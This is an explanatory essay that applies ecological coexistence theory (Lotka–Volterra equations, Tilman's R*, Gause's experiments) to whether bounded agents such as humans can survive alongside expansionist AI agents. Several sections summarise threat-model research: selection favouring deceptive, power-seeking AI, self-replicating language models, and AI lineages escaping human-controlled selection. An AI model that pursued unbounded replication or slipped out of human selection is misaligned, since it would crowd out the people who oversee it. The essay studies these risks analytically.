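# Can bounded AI agents coexist with expansionist ones? What ecological theory says, and where it stops applying

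## What are bounded and expansionist agents, and why might one displace the other?

In AI research, an agent is anything that acts to bring about some outcomes rather than others, such as a person, a company, or a software system that plans and carries out tasks by itself. A *bounded* agent has goals that a limited amount of resources can fully meet, and anything beyond that amount is worth little or nothing to it. An *expansionist* agent always prefers more resources, or more copies of itself, however much it already has. Philosophers and AI researchers have asked whether bounded agents, a group that roughly includes humans, could last in a world that also contains expansionist ones. Ecologists study a closely related question, which is when two populations of plants or animals that draw on the same environment can both persist.

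### Wants that stop and wants that do not

Thirst is a satiable want. A thirsty person will go to some trouble to get water, but stops after drinking enough. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the example of oxygen. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but hardly anyone keeps a growing stockpile of oxygen canisters at home. Some AI systems may already have satiable wants. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares these wants to hunger. Its main candidate is a desire for a high score from whatever grades the system's work, which a developer could grant using almost no resources.

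A *homeostatic* agent is a bounded agent with several drives, each of which switches on when something runs low and off when the agent has restored it. A house with a thermostat, a humidifier and a float valve in the water tank works this way. Each device starts at its own threshold and stops when the level returns to normal, so none of them keeps adding heat or water without limit.

An agent is bounded only if all of its wants can be fully satisfied. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that an agent with a satiable desire for oxygen and an insatiable desire to improve the world is insatiable overall. An AI could meet nearly all its goals with the output of one nuclear power plant and still have a use for every other resource in the universe because of one remaining goal. By this standard people are only roughly bounded, since most would take much more wealth if it came easily.

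A firm that reinvests all its profits is an everyday example of an expansionist agent. At a return of 10 percent a year, it doubles in size every seven years or a little more, and its policy sets no size at which to stop. An expansionist might want resources in order to make something with them, like the machine in the standard AI safety example whose only goal is to produce paperclips. Or it might want growth itself and have no further use for what it gathers. In the literature, an agent with this second motive is called a *locust*.

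A paperclip maker and a locust can behave identically for a long time, because both begin by gathering as many resources as possible. They differ in how they respond to waste. If two paperclip makers are burning half their resources in a race, each would prefer an agreement to slow down, since the resources saved could become paperclips. A locust has no goal besides growth, so it would gain nothing from that agreement. The paperclip maker must also divert resources from growth at some point to make any paperclips, which a locust never has to do. *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (Assadi) describes how, in a civilization that spreads through space without coordination, agents that use resources for anything besides duplicating themselves might gradually lose out to agents that only duplicate themselves.

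### The selection argument

The worry about bounded agents is an argument from natural selection. In its barest form it has four steps.

1. Agents vary in how much they gather and in how much of it they put into further growth.
2. Those that gather and reinvest more leave more copies or successors, which resemble them.
3. The resources that all of them need are finite.
4. The growing population therefore takes over what the bounded agents live on, and the bounded agents disappear.

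*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) contains an early and careful version of this argument. Bostrom imagines uploads, which are human minds running as software. An upload can copy itself almost instantly and the copy needs no childhood, so a population of uploads might double in days or less. Some uploads, which Bostrom calls eudaemonic agents, would keep their hobbies, friendships and inner lives. Others would drop whatever did not help them compete. The eudaemonic agents might guard against random changes in their copies by checking each one against the original, but Bostrom thinks they would still be outcompeted, because some people alive today would already choose to copy themselves as often as they could. The argument therefore requires only a mixed starting population and faithful copying, without any new traits evolving.

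Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies this reasoning to AI systems. The biologist Richard Lewontin had set out three conditions under which natural selection operates on anything: individuals differ (variation), later ones resemble earlier ones (retention), and some variants spread faster than others (differential fitness). Hendrycks argues that AI will meet all three, because companies and armies will want different systems, developers will build new systems out of old ones, and users will copy whatever works best. Deception and the pursuit of power would then spread wherever they help a system to spread. No system has to intend this, just as male lions kill cubs fathered by rivals without intending to spread their own genes.

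The spread of farming is one historical case that fits the four steps fairly well. Farming yields more food per acre than foraging, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win when they fought foragers over land. Assadi notes that early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, and that most people, given the choice, would probably not have destroyed the foraging way of life. Foragers had to move, die or take up farming. A bounded way of life can therefore vanish even if the people who lived it, or their children, survive by adopting another.

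Experiments with language models have begun to test the early steps. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) put twenty AI agents into a market where each answered one arithmetic problem per round for 25 rounds. All ran on the same model and differed only in their written instructions. In one version, agents started with 1,000 units, earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong, and paid one for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of the instructions from one of the five most profitable survivors. The average agent at the start wrote 309 tokens and so lost 209 units a round, which would bankrupt it in the fifth round (my calculation from the paper's averages). In 8 of 10 runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder. In a control that removed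 agents at random, this never happened, and an average of 6.7 of the twenty founding lines remained.

So selection can sweep quickly through a population of AI agents, even when nobody tells them the rules, as in this experiment. But this market favored frugal agents. Average output fell from 309 tokens to 160 and accuracy from 37 percent to 10, because the market charged for words and did not reward correct answers. When Pilgrim and colleagues fined wrong answers instead, about five founding lines survived on average and accuracy rose to 94 percent. The second step of the argument assumes that the environment rewards gathering and growing, which is not always true. The experiment also held the population at twenty, so it could not show what happens when a successful line is free to expand.

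Outside such a market, reproducing by teaching its offspring is still too expensive and technically out of reach for a large model. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, got very small language models to reproduce with heritable errors and improve under selection, and found that five leading commercial models could write a working replicator of this kind. A large model can copy its own file exactly, using few resources. Hintze correctly observes that exact copies do not evolve, but by Bostrom's reasoning they could still crowd others out.

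### Who does the selecting?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, separate two situations that the four steps do not distinguish. In "breeder" scenarios, humans set the criteria and control which systems reproduce, as a farmer does with cattle. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises from an open environment and nobody controls it. The selection argument is strongest in ecosystem scenarios, but AI is currently much closer to the breeder scenario. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) is optimistic for this reason, arguing that because people select AI for being useful to them, the likely result is AI that flatters people rather than AI that tries to conquer them. Even *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), which is about systems that design their own successors, grants that humans will at first decide which lineages receive computing power.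 The matter is still disputed, and Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, reports publishing a critical commentary on *Evolvable AI* in the same journal, together with a reply from its authors.

The optimists seem right about the present. How long that lasts depends on whether the people who select AI systems can tell useful ones from those that only appear useful, and on whether AI continues to need people. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) builds a mathematical model around these two conditions, with two types of AI behavior. An aligned instance spends some of its resources on a service to humans, while a self-directed instance spends everything on replicating itself, which makes it very nearly a pure expansionist. Instances of one AI lineage share software and hardware, so a single failure can hit many of them at once, and humans then do much of the restoring.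 If people restore the helpful instances first, helping people works like insurance, and a lineage that mixes both behaviors can outgrow a purely self-directed one over the long run, even though it puts less into replication.

The insurance loses its value if people restore the wrong instances too often, or if AI lineages learn to restore themselves. Lo and Zhao also find that selection can favor some help for humans, but too little for them to survive. But when AI lineages cannot restore themselves, AI declines along with the human population, and under the model's assumptions AI never drives human numbers to zero.

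Suppose that humans do lose control of which systems multiply. Assadi uses the term *evolutionary future* for a world that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen, and names three conditions that could each prevent it:

- a world government that bans practices which are advantageous but unwanted;
- coordination among states or other powers strong enough to achieve the same thing by agreement;
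- a defensive advantage so strong that a community can ignore its competitors and live as it likes.

Assadi finds it difficult to see how an evolutionary future could be avoided without at least one of these three conditions. If it can't be, such a future is at least as likely as the failure of all three. For illustration, if each condition had an even chance of failing, given that those before it had failed, the chance of all three failing would be one in eight. Assadi does not argue for any particular figure. Of the three conditions, only defensive advantage would let bounded agents persist without anyone restraining the expansionists.

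### Niches and rivalrous resources

A simpler reply comes from ecology. Most environments support many species, including slow-growing ones, without a government to prevent conflict. These species can coexist because they do not all depend on the same resources.

The reply concerns the third step, which treats "resources" as one pool. A resource is *rivalrous* when one agent's use of it takes it away from others. Energy and land are rivalrous, but software is not, since a million agents can run the same program without using it up. Agents compete only over the rivalrous resources they both use. Ecologists call the set of resources and conditions on which a species can maintain itself its *niche*, and the term can also be applied to agents. A human niche includes breathable air, drinkable water, farmland and a narrow range of temperatures. An AI system needs electricity, chips and some way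 to shed heat. These niches differ a good deal, but both require energy and part of the Earth's surface.

How much that overlap matters is unsettled. Hintze cites the ecological principle of competitive exclusion, which holds that two species cannot stably share one niche, but says "we cannot answer" whether AI competes with humans for the same niche. Bostrom had earlier argued that many fitness-maximizing agents would be harmless or even useful to eudaemonic ones, and that the threat comes from those that shrink the niches in which eudaemonic agents can live.

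### What losing could mean

"Displace" can mean several things. Bostrom says a type can be outcompeted in two senses: it can lose its resources and die out, or it can continue, perhaps in undiminished numbers, as a steadily falling fraction of everything. In an intermediate case, it survives on less than it had. It may also lose nothing. The table uses invented figures, with bounded and expansionist agents each starting with 100 units of some rivalrous resource.

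| Outcome | Bounded agents end with | Expansionists end with |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | 0 | 10,000 |
| Coexistence with an absolute loss | 40 | 9,960 |
| Coexistence with only a relative loss | 100 | 9,900 |
| Coexistence with no loss | 100 | 100 |

The outcomes can also follow one another. Suppose both groups start with 100 units of resources. The expansionists grow by 10 percent a year, using unclaimed resources, while the bounded agents stay at 100. After 48 years the expansionists hold about 9,700 units, and the bounded agents' share has dropped from half to 1 percent, although they have lost nothing. If the world contains 10,000 units, the unclaimed resources run out during the following year, and the expansionists can then grow only by taking from the bounded agents.

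Bostrom doubts that eudaemonic agents could keep their property in the long run. He regards even a purely relative loss as a disaster, because resources that might have supported worthwhile lives would go to something else. But that is a judgment about the universe as a whole. A bounded agent that has all it wants has, by definition, little or no use for the other 9,900 units, and it may even gain if expansionists enlarge the total and some of the increase reaches it.

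Absolute losses are harder to dismiss, but how much they matter to a bounded agent depends on how much it needs. An agent that needs 30 units of resources can fall from 100 to 40 and still meet all its goals, but if it falls below 30, it can no longer meet them all.

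## When can two competitors share an environment?

A bounded population that shrinks in competition with expansionists may settle at a lower level or disappear. Ecologists have a fairly exact account of what determines which outcome occurs. It began in the 1920s with a pair of equations, which the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause soon tested on microscopic organisms.

### Gause's test tubes

Gause's *The Struggle for Existence* (1934) describes experiments with *Paramecium*, a single-celled animal that lives in water and eats bacteria. Each tube held 5 cubic centimeters of salt solution and started with 20 animals of one species, or 20 of each of two species. Every day Gause spun the tubes in a centrifuge to sink the animals, then replaced the old liquid with fresh liquid containing a fixed dose of bacteria. He also removed a tenth of each population every day to count it, and destroyed the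 sample. The food supply therefore stayed the same throughout, and each tube contained only one niche.

Each species on its own grew quickly and then leveled off. At the lowest food level, *P. aurelia* leveled off at 105 units of volume and *P. caudatum* at 64. Doubling the food roughly doubled both figures, so food limited their growth. In a shared tube, both species grew for about five days, to roughly 65 units of *P. aurelia* and 25 of *P. caudatum*. A unit of *P. caudatum* eats 1.64 times as much as a unit of *P. aurelia*, so together they ate as much as 106 units of *P. aurelia* would, which was the whole food supply. After that, either species could grow only by taking food from the other. *P. caudatum* dwindled and finally disappeared.

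The daily sampling caused this second phase. It removed a tenth of each species every day, and *P. aurelia*, which multiplied faster, regained its own losses plus a little of what its competitor had lost. But its advantage depended on the environment. The bacterium Gause used as food produced waste that slowed *P. caudatum*, and without that bacterium *P. caudatum* multiplied faster than *P. aurelia*.

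The loss of *P. caudatum* is an example of competitive exclusion, the principle that Hintze cites. Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence*, a textbook figure on Gause's work, also shows *P. caudatum* coexisting with a third species, *P. bursaria*. *P. bursaria* fed mainly on yeast cells, while *P. caudatum* fed mainly on floating bacteria.

In its first days in the shared tubes, *P. caudatum* grew slightly better than it did alone. A period in which both populations do well is therefore weak evidence that they will coexist once resources run short. This also applies to the earlier example, in which the expansionists did not harm the bounded agents for 48 years.

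### The Lotka–Volterra equations

Gause was testing equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra had published in quick succession. Neither had AI in mind, so applying them to AI agents is an extrapolation, and the figures below are invented. Write N_B for the size of the bounded population and N_E for the size of the expansionist one. Their rates of change are:

dN_B/dt = r_B × N_B × (1 − (N_B + α_BE × N_E) / K_B)

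dN_E/dt = r_E × N_E × (1 − (N_E + α_EB × N_B) / K_E)

The growth rate r is how fast a population multiplies when it is small and has no competitors. Its *carrying capacity* K is the size the environment can sustain without competitors. The *competition coefficient* α_BE is how much one unit of E reduces B's growth, compared with one more unit of B. LibreTexts' *Lotka Volterra formulation* explains that a coefficient of 2 means each competitor reduces a population's growth as much as two of its own members would, and a coefficient of one half means it takes two competitors to reduce growth as much as one member would.

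K_E is the size at which the environment stops the expansionist's growth, not a size it aims for. K_B may be either that kind of limit or the size at which the bounded agents have enough.

Can B survive? Suppose that the expansionists have filled the environment, so that N_E equals K_E, and that only a few bounded agents remain, so that N_B is close to zero. The first equation then gives each remaining unit of B a growth rate of r_B × (1 − α_BE × K_E / K_B). This is positive, and B recovers, only if:

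K_B > α_BE × K_E

In other words, B can spread when rare only if a full population of expansionists leaves some of B's capacity unused. Likewise, rare expansionists can spread only if K_E exceeds α_EB × K_B. When both conditions hold, each population recovers whenever it becomes rare, which ecologists call *stable coexistence*.

Let K_B be 100, K_E 400, α_BE 0.2 and α_EB 0.5. The expansionists use up 0.2 × 400 = 80 units of B's capacity, which is less than 100, so B persists. Setting both rates of change to zero gives the level at which it settles:

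N_B = (K_B − α_BE × K_E) / (1 − α_BE × α_EB) = (100 − 80) / (1 − 0.1) ≈ 22

The table repeats this calculation for other values of K_E and leaves everything else unchanged.

| Expansionists' carrying capacity | Bounded agents settle at | Expansionists settle at |
|---|---|---|
| No expansionists | 100 | 0 |
| 100 | 89 | 56 |
| 200 | 67 | 167 |
| 300 | 44 | 278 |
| 400 | 22 | 389 |
| 500 | 0 | 500 |

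With K_E at 400, the two populations coexist stably, but B has lost 78 percent of what it had. Ecologists use "coexistence" for any outcome in which both populations persist, so a finding that humans could coexist with expansionist AI would not rule out a very large absolute loss for humans. The significance of the loss also depends on what N counts. If N counts individuals, the 22 that remain might each live as well as before. If it measures the resources of a fixed group, everyone in the group has become poorer, and 22 units would be too few for the agent in the earlier example, which needed 30.

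The last row shows a second danger, which is growth in the expansionists' capacity. When K_E reaches 500, the expansionists use up all of B's capacity and B disappears, even though the two kinds of agent overlap no more than they did at the start. An expansionist that keeps improving its technology might raise its capacity this way. If K_E starts at 100 and grows by 10 percent a year, it passes 500 in about 17 years. With greater overlap, the expansionists exclude B at a lower capacity. If α_BE is 0.5 instead of 0.2, they use up all 100 units of B's capacity when K_E reaches 200.

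The growth rates r_B and r_E do not appear in either condition. In this model, an expansionist that multiplies quickly fills the environment sooner, but its speed alone does not let it exclude a competitor. Growth rates can matter a good deal when something keeps removing members of both populations, as in Gause's experiments. Judged by food use, a full population of *P. caudatum* takes up 1.64 × 64 = 105 units of *P. aurelia*'s capacity, which is all of it, and a full population of *P. aurelia* likewise takes up all of *P. caudatum*'s. The equations alone give a tie, which one species broke by regrowing faster after each day's sampling.

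If neither population can recover from rarity, whichever established itself first keeps the other out, which ecologists call a *priority effect*. Suppose α_BE is 0.5 and α_EB is 5, with the original capacities of 100 and 400. An established bounded population would then take up 500 units of the expansionists' capacity, more than the 400 they have, so the first few expansionists would die out. Humans are the incumbents, so this case might favor them. But each unit of B would have to hinder the expansionists five times as much as one of their own units does, perhaps through laws or force, and the protection would fail once K_E passed 500.

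### Overlap, fitness and recovery

The ecologist Peter Chesson built these conditions into a more general account, now called modern coexistence theory. In *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* (2000), he measures stable coexistence by the long-term rate at which each population recovers from low density, and divides the mechanisms behind it into two kinds. *Equalizing* mechanisms reduce the difference in average fitness, or competitive ability, between the two populations. *Stabilizing* mechanisms increase how much each population limits its own growth relative to its competitor's. Stable coexistence always requires some stabilization, because equalizing mechanisms alone can only slow the loss of the weaker competitor.

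Two quantities summarize the position of a pair. *Niche overlap*, written ρ, is 0 when the populations do not affect each other and 1 when members of the other population are, on average, as much of a hindrance as members of one's own. The *fitness ratio*, κ_B/κ_E, compares the two populations' average competitive ability. In terms of the equations above:

ρ = √(α_BE × α_EB)

κ_B/κ_E = (K_B / K_E) × √(α_EB / α_BE)

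The populations coexist stably when:

ρ < κ_B/κ_E < 1/ρ

The left-hand inequality restates the earlier condition for B to recover, and the right-hand one restates the condition for E. If ρ is small, the permitted range is wide, and a much weaker competitor can survive. As ρ approaches 1, the range shrinks to nothing, and even a slight advantage leads to the exclusion of the weaker competitor.

In the worked example, ρ is 0.32, the fitness ratio is 0.40 and 1/ρ is 3.16. B persists despite being less than half as fit as its rival because the overlap, ρ, is low. Raising K_E to 500 leaves ρ unchanged but lowers the fitness ratio to 0.32, the point at which B is excluded. Raising α_BE to 0.5 is worse for B because ρ rises to 0.50 and the fitness ratio falls to 0.25. A policy that changes how much expansionists interfere with humans would therefore usually change both overlap and fitness.

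Ecologists can also test for recovery directly, by introducing a few members of one species into an established population of the other and measuring their growth. *Competition contributes to both warm and cool range edges* uses a measure called sensitivity to competition, the proportion of its growth rate that the rare species loses to competition. A sensitivity above 1 means that the rare species shrinks. In the worked example, B's sensitivity is 0.8 and the expansionists' is only 0.125.

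This is a good test for two competitors, but it has gaps. *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* (Clark, Shoemaker and colleagues, 2025) reviews the main ones. One gap is that some species need a minimum population before they can grow, which ecologists call an Allee effect. Such a species could persist while numerous but be unable to recover from a severe loss. An industrial society plausibly has this property, since a few thousand people could not run a chip factory or a modern hospital, though this is an inference and not part of the review.

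With three or more species, the ability of each to recover when rare no longer guarantees that all will last. They may, for example, displace one another in a cycle, as in rock–paper–scissors. Chance can also end coexistence, because a long run of bad years can wipe out a population that does well on average. Clark and colleagues cite models in which a more variable environment therefore shortens the time species coexist, even though it speeds up the recovery of rare species.

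### Restraint protects the other side

It seems natural to think that moderate agents survive because they are moderate. The equations give a different answer. Chesson's rule for two competitors, which Invasive Plants Western USA quotes in a review of the theory, is that a species cannot exclude another if it limits itself more than it limits the other. To see where this comes from, divide both sides of the condition for B's survival by K_B × K_E:

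1/K_E > α_BE / K_B

The left side is the effect of one unit of E on E's own growth, and the right side is its effect on B's growth. Both are effects of the expansionists, so the condition for B's survival does not depend on how strongly B limits itself. K_B appears on the right only because α_BE is measured relative to B's effect on itself. If B starts to limit itself twice as strongly, K_B and α_BE both halve, and their quotient stays the same.

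The bounded agents' restraint still appears in the condition for the expansionists' survival, where it makes it easier for the expansionists to spread. The table shows what happens in the worked example when either side doubles its restraint.

| | Bounded agents settle at | Expansionists settle at |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 22 | 389 |
| Bounded agents limit themselves twice as strongly | 11 | 395 |
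| Expansionists limit themselves twice as strongly | 63 | 184 |

Intuitively, this kind of self-restraint takes effect when a population is large. A homeostatic agent whose stores are nearly empty gathers as hard as it can, so its capacity for satisfaction makes no difference when its survival is in doubt. An agent that yielded to competitors even when short of resources would be worse off still, because yielding would increase the expansionists' effect on it.

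Two bounded populations can therefore share an environment, because each one's restraint leaves room for the other. When a bounded population shares an environment with an expansionist one, only the expansionist population benefits from the other's restraint, and the bounded population's prospects depend on what limits the expansionists.

Expansionist agents, by definition, have no limit on what they want, so something external has to limit their growth. Clark and colleagues describe one such limit in forests, where the insects and diseases that attack a particular kind of tree build up as that tree becomes common, which gives rare trees an advantage. A rule that taxed or broke up the largest AI lineages would work in a similar way (this is an inference). A shortage could also limit expansionists. If they run out of chips while energy and land are still plentiful, they stop growing before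 they use up what humans need.

But if the same single resource limits both populations, B has no such protection. The winner is whichever population can maintain itself on the lowest level of that resource, which ecologists write as R*. Clark and colleagues summarize a more general result from 1970 by the ecologist Simon Levin. In a large class of models, the number of species that coexist at a stable equilibrium cannot exceed the number of independent factors that limit them. These factors need not be resources. They can include a predator or, presumably, a regulator that treats the two kinds of agent differently.

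### How the theory has fared in experiments

Mühlbauer, Schulze and colleagues (2020), in *gauseR*, used modern software to refit the equations to Gause's own competition data and found a close match for the two *Paramecium* species. They could not fit the equations to a well-known experiment in which predatory mites hunted other mites across a grid of oranges and the populations rose and fell in cycles of changing size. Fitting existing data is also a fairly easy test, because researchers adjust the coefficients until the curve matches.

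Gause ran a harder test with two species of yeast. Yeast in a closed tube stops growing when its own alcohol poisons it, so he could predict the competition coefficients from how much alcohol each species produced, then compare them with coefficients calculated from the growth of the mixed population. With some oxygen in the tubes, both methods gave 1.25 for the effect of the second species on the first. With almost no oxygen, the alcohol measurements gave 2.08 and the growth curves gave 3.05, probably because other waste products also affected growth. The theory did well here when Gause had correctly identified the one thing that limited growth. The results also show that a competition coefficient depends on conditions as well as on the two species, since a little oxygen cut the coefficient calculated from growth by more than half.

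Evidence since then is extensive but patchy. Clark and colleagues report strong experimental support for the idea that the species with the lowest R* wins, though mostly from grasslands and floating algae. They also found that measured recovery rates vary greatly, and largely unpredictably, with conditions. Most studies estimate the coefficients from short experiments and calculate whether the species should coexist, but don't then test the prediction. Clark and colleagues argue that such tests should be routine.

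*An Experimental Validation Test of Ecological Coexistence Theory to Forecast Extinction* (Terry, 2024) is one of the few direct tests of coexistence theory. Terry kept small populations of a fruit fly from cool highland forest, 60 in each treatment, and warmed them by 0.4°C each generation. Some treatments included a heat-tolerant competitor. Under steady warming with the competitor, the theory predicted that the highland fly would disappear in about generation 8. On average it disappeared in generation 6, at the temperature where coexistence was most likely according to the theory. Individual populations varied widely around that average.

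Terry considers the result encouraging, given how many of the theory's assumptions the experiment violated. The theory also correctly captured how competition and temperature swings combined. But the system was simple, every fly was counted, and Terry had estimated the coefficients from the same experiment. A forecast for humans and AI systems would have none of these advantages. It seems reasonable to use the theory to identify what coexistence depends on, but not to predict dates.

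Studies also disagree about whether niche overlap or fitness differences usually decide the outcome. In *Species interactions constrain adaptation and preserve ecological stability*, an experiment with yeast and bacteria, fitness differences accounted for 48 percent of the variation in how strongly pairs coexisted, and niche differences for less than 9 percent. The experiment measured fitness differences as the ratio of the two carrying capacities, the same ratio that leads to B's exclusion in the worked example. *Slope Aspect Modulates Alpine Meadow Spatial Homogeneity Through Niche Differences*, a field study of mountain plants, treats niche differences as more important. Probably neither is more important in general.

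A deeper objection is that theories built around exclusion predict too much of it. Simha (2022) argues that natural communities are too diverse for exclusion to be the expected result of competition, and that expecting it has led ecologists to look for reasons why species fail to coexist. This is a good reason not to assume that bounded agents must lose. It is weaker evidence that they would survive, because the species in a long-established community are the ones that have survived each other so far, and an expansionist AI would be a newcomer.

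Scale may explain part of the mismatch. *A native annual forb locally excludes a closely related introduced species* describes two wildflowers that grow in the same patches of oak savanna, although the native one excluded the introduced one in a controlled experiment. A species that is excluded from one spot can evidently remain in the wider landscape.

Another possible explanation is that one competitor is displacing the other slowly. *Theoretical community ecology* suggests asking how long two species will coexist instead of whether they will do so forever, and finds that competitors of nearly equal strength can coexist for a long time even if they use the same resources. This happens in the worked example near the threshold. If K_E rises to 600 and B's growth rate r_B is 10 percent a year, a rare bounded population shrinks by about 2 percent a year and takes roughly 35 years to halve.

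## Do frugal agents outcompete fast-growing ones?

When a single resource limits two populations, the one that can live on less of it should win. The American ecologist David Tilman developed this idea into a theory of resource competition around 1980. The theory may favor bounded agents, because an agent with modest goals seems likely to get by on less. It also describes conditions in which fast-growing populations outcompete frugal ones, which depend mainly on how quickly members die or drop out.

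### The lowest level a population can live on

The Lotka–Volterra equations leave out whatever the populations are competing for. Tilman's theory includes it. Let R be the amount of the resource still available, such as the phosphorus left in a lake or the unused power on an electricity grid. Each population then grows, per member, at the rate:

μ × R / (k + R) − m

Here μ is the fastest rate at which members can multiply when the resource is plentiful, and k is the level of R at which they multiply half as fast. A low k means that a population does well on little. The *loss rate* m is the rate at which members die or otherwise disappear. Setting the whole expression to zero and solving for R gives the level at which the population just maintains itself:

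R* = k × m / (μ − m)

When the resource level R is above R*, the population grows and uses more of the resource, so R falls. When R is below R*, the population shrinks and R recovers. A population living alone therefore brings R to its R* and holds it there. Any competitor with a higher R* then dies out.

Suppose a frugal agent has a μ of 0.6 and a k of 1, while a fast grower has a μ of 2 and a k of 8. These figures are invented. The table shows which agent wins at different loss rates.

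| Loss rate m | Frugal agent's R* | Fast grower's R* | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.42 | Frugal agent |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.89 | Frugal agent |
| 0.4 | 2.00 | 2.00 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 5.00 | 2.67 | Fast grower |
| 0.6 | None | 3.43 | Fast grower |

The two agents tie at a loss rate of 0.4 because both multiply at that rate when the resource level, R, is 2. Below 2 the frugal agent multiplies faster, and above 2 the fast grower does. If losses are lower than 0.4, the competitors can draw the resource down below 2, where the frugal agent does better. If losses are higher, neither can survive below 2, so they compete where the fast grower does better. At a loss rate of 0.6, the frugal agent can't replace its losses however much of the resource there is.

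The frugal agent can appear to be losing for some time before it wins. At a loss rate of 0.1 and with 10 units of the resource available, the fast grower expands more than twice as fast as the frugal agent. The fast grower starts to shrink only when the resource level, R, drops below 0.42. Once the frugal agent has brought R down to 0.2, the fast-growing population halves about every 14 units of time.

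### Tests of the rule

Tilman worked with algae, which suit the theory because researchers can grow them in a *chemostat*, a vessel where fresh nutrient solution flows in at a steady rate and the same volume of culture flows out. The outflow sets the loss rate. To test the theory, researchers usually measure how each species grows alone, calculate its R*, and then grow the species together. *Competition and nutrient kinetics along a temperature gradient* describes such a test with two freshwater algae that both need silicate. Their separate growth measurements implied that *Asterionella* would win below 20°C and *Synedra* above it, and they did.

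The rule also holds for light. In *Competition for Light Between Phytoplankton Species*, Huisman, Jonker and colleagues (1999) found that the species able to survive on the least light when grown alone was the one that succeeded in mixed cultures.

Animals are harder to test, since few can be kept in a vessel until their numbers settle. Murrell and Juliano (2012) avoided this problem with three mosquito species in *Competitive Abilities in Experimental Microcosms Are Accurately Predicted by a Demographic Index*. They put 40 larvae of one species into a beaker of water with 0.5, 1 or 1.5 grams of litter, made up of dead oak leaves and crickets, which feed the microbes that the larvae eat. From the number, size and timing of the adult females that emerged, they estimated how much litter each species needed to replace itself. The estimates were 0.12 grams for *Aedes albopictus*, 0.37 for *Aedes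 aegypti* and 0.94 for *Culex pipiens*. When they raised the species in pairs in separate beakers, the competitive ranking matched this order, with *Aedes albopictus* the strongest.

This is good evidence for the ranking but weaker evidence for the exact values, because two of the three estimates lie below the smallest amount of litter tested. The trials also followed only one generation, so no species had time to exclude another.

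In *Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities*, Gallego and Narwani (2022) filled 16 outdoor tubs with lake water and kept them for 10 weeks. Some tubs were short of light, nitrogen or phosphorus, and others had a balanced supply. Species with a lower R* in the laboratory tended to become more common in the tubs, but mostly because one alga, *Desmodesmus armatus*, came to dominate in several treatments. The result would be much more convincing if several species had each done as predicted.

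Ecologists have argued over how to count the evidence. Gallego and Narwani report that a 2005 review by Thomas Miller and colleagues found that about 75 percent of tests supported the theory's predictions. For the R* rule, the review counted eight studies in favor and five against. Wilson, Spijkerman and Huisman reread all 13 in *Is There Really Insufficient Support for Tilman's R\* Concept?* (2007) and concluded that 12 supported the rule and the other was not a proper test. In *Evaluating support for the resource-ratio hypothesis* (2007), Miller, Burns and colleagues replied that they had never denied that most good experiments agreed with Tilman. They objected that few of the 1,333 papers citing Tilman's work contained a well-designed test, and that most of those used freshwater algae or plants in laboratories.

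Both sides have a point, and their claims are compatible. The rule is reliable for small organisms that compete for one known resource in a well-mixed container. Nobody has shown that it is as reliable for large animals, let alone for agents that trade, plan and own property.

### Rapid turnover favors fast growers

For a population of AI agents, the loss rate would cover anything that ends a running copy, such as a company shutting it down, a customer replacing it with a newer model, or its chips wearing out. If the rates in the table are per year, a loss rate of 0.1 means that a copy runs for ten years on average, and 0.5 means two years. The frugal agent would win if copies ran for more than two and a half years on average, and the fast grower would win if they ran for less.

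Current AI systems seem closer to the fast-moving case, since developers replace their models often. Unlike an extinct species, a model can return after every running copy stops, because its owner can restart it from a stored file.

The most thorough test of turnover comes from soil bacteria. In *Mortality causes universal changes in microbial community composition*, Abreu, Friedman and colleagues (2019) grew five species in every possible pair. Each day they moved a fraction of each culture into fresh food and discarded the rest, with six treatments that kept between a tenth and a millionth. When they kept a tenth, the slower-growing species excluded the faster one in seven of the ten pairs, and the other three pairs coexisted. As they discarded more, the advantage shifted to the faster growers. The slowest species, *Pseudomonas veronii*, won when they kept a tenth but lost to the fast-growing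 *Enterobacter aerogenes* when they kept a ten-thousandth, even though it could have survived that treatment alone.

Between these extremes, some pairs coexisted, while in others the species that started out more common won. A gradual increase in turnover might therefore suddenly change which competitor dominates, and reversing the increase might not immediately reverse the outcome.

These experiments support the claim about turnover better than they support R*, because Abreu and colleagues measured growth rates and competitive success but not the minimum level of food each species needed. They suggest that slow growers may simply cope better in crowded cultures that have stopped growing.

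They also explain their results with a version of the Lotka–Volterra equations that includes losses, and this version changes the earlier worked example. There, a full population of expansionists used up 80 percent of the bounded agents' capacity, and the bounded agents survived at 22 units. If both populations also suffer losses at rate m, that 80 percent must be multiplied by:

(1 − m/r_E) / (1 − m/r_B)

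Suppose the bounded agents can grow by 10 percent a year and the expansionists by 20 percent. The bounded agents disappear once losses reach about 3.3 percent a year, whereas without competitors they could withstand losses of up to 10 percent. Growth rates now determine survival, although they made no difference to it in the original equations.

Other experiments show how much the crossing point can vary. *Phytoplankton competition along a gradient of dilution rates* reports chemostat experiments with algae from Lake Constance. Without silicon, a different green alga dominated at low, intermediate and high dilution rates. With plenty of silicon, one diatom species won at every rate up to 1.6 per day and lost only at 2.0.

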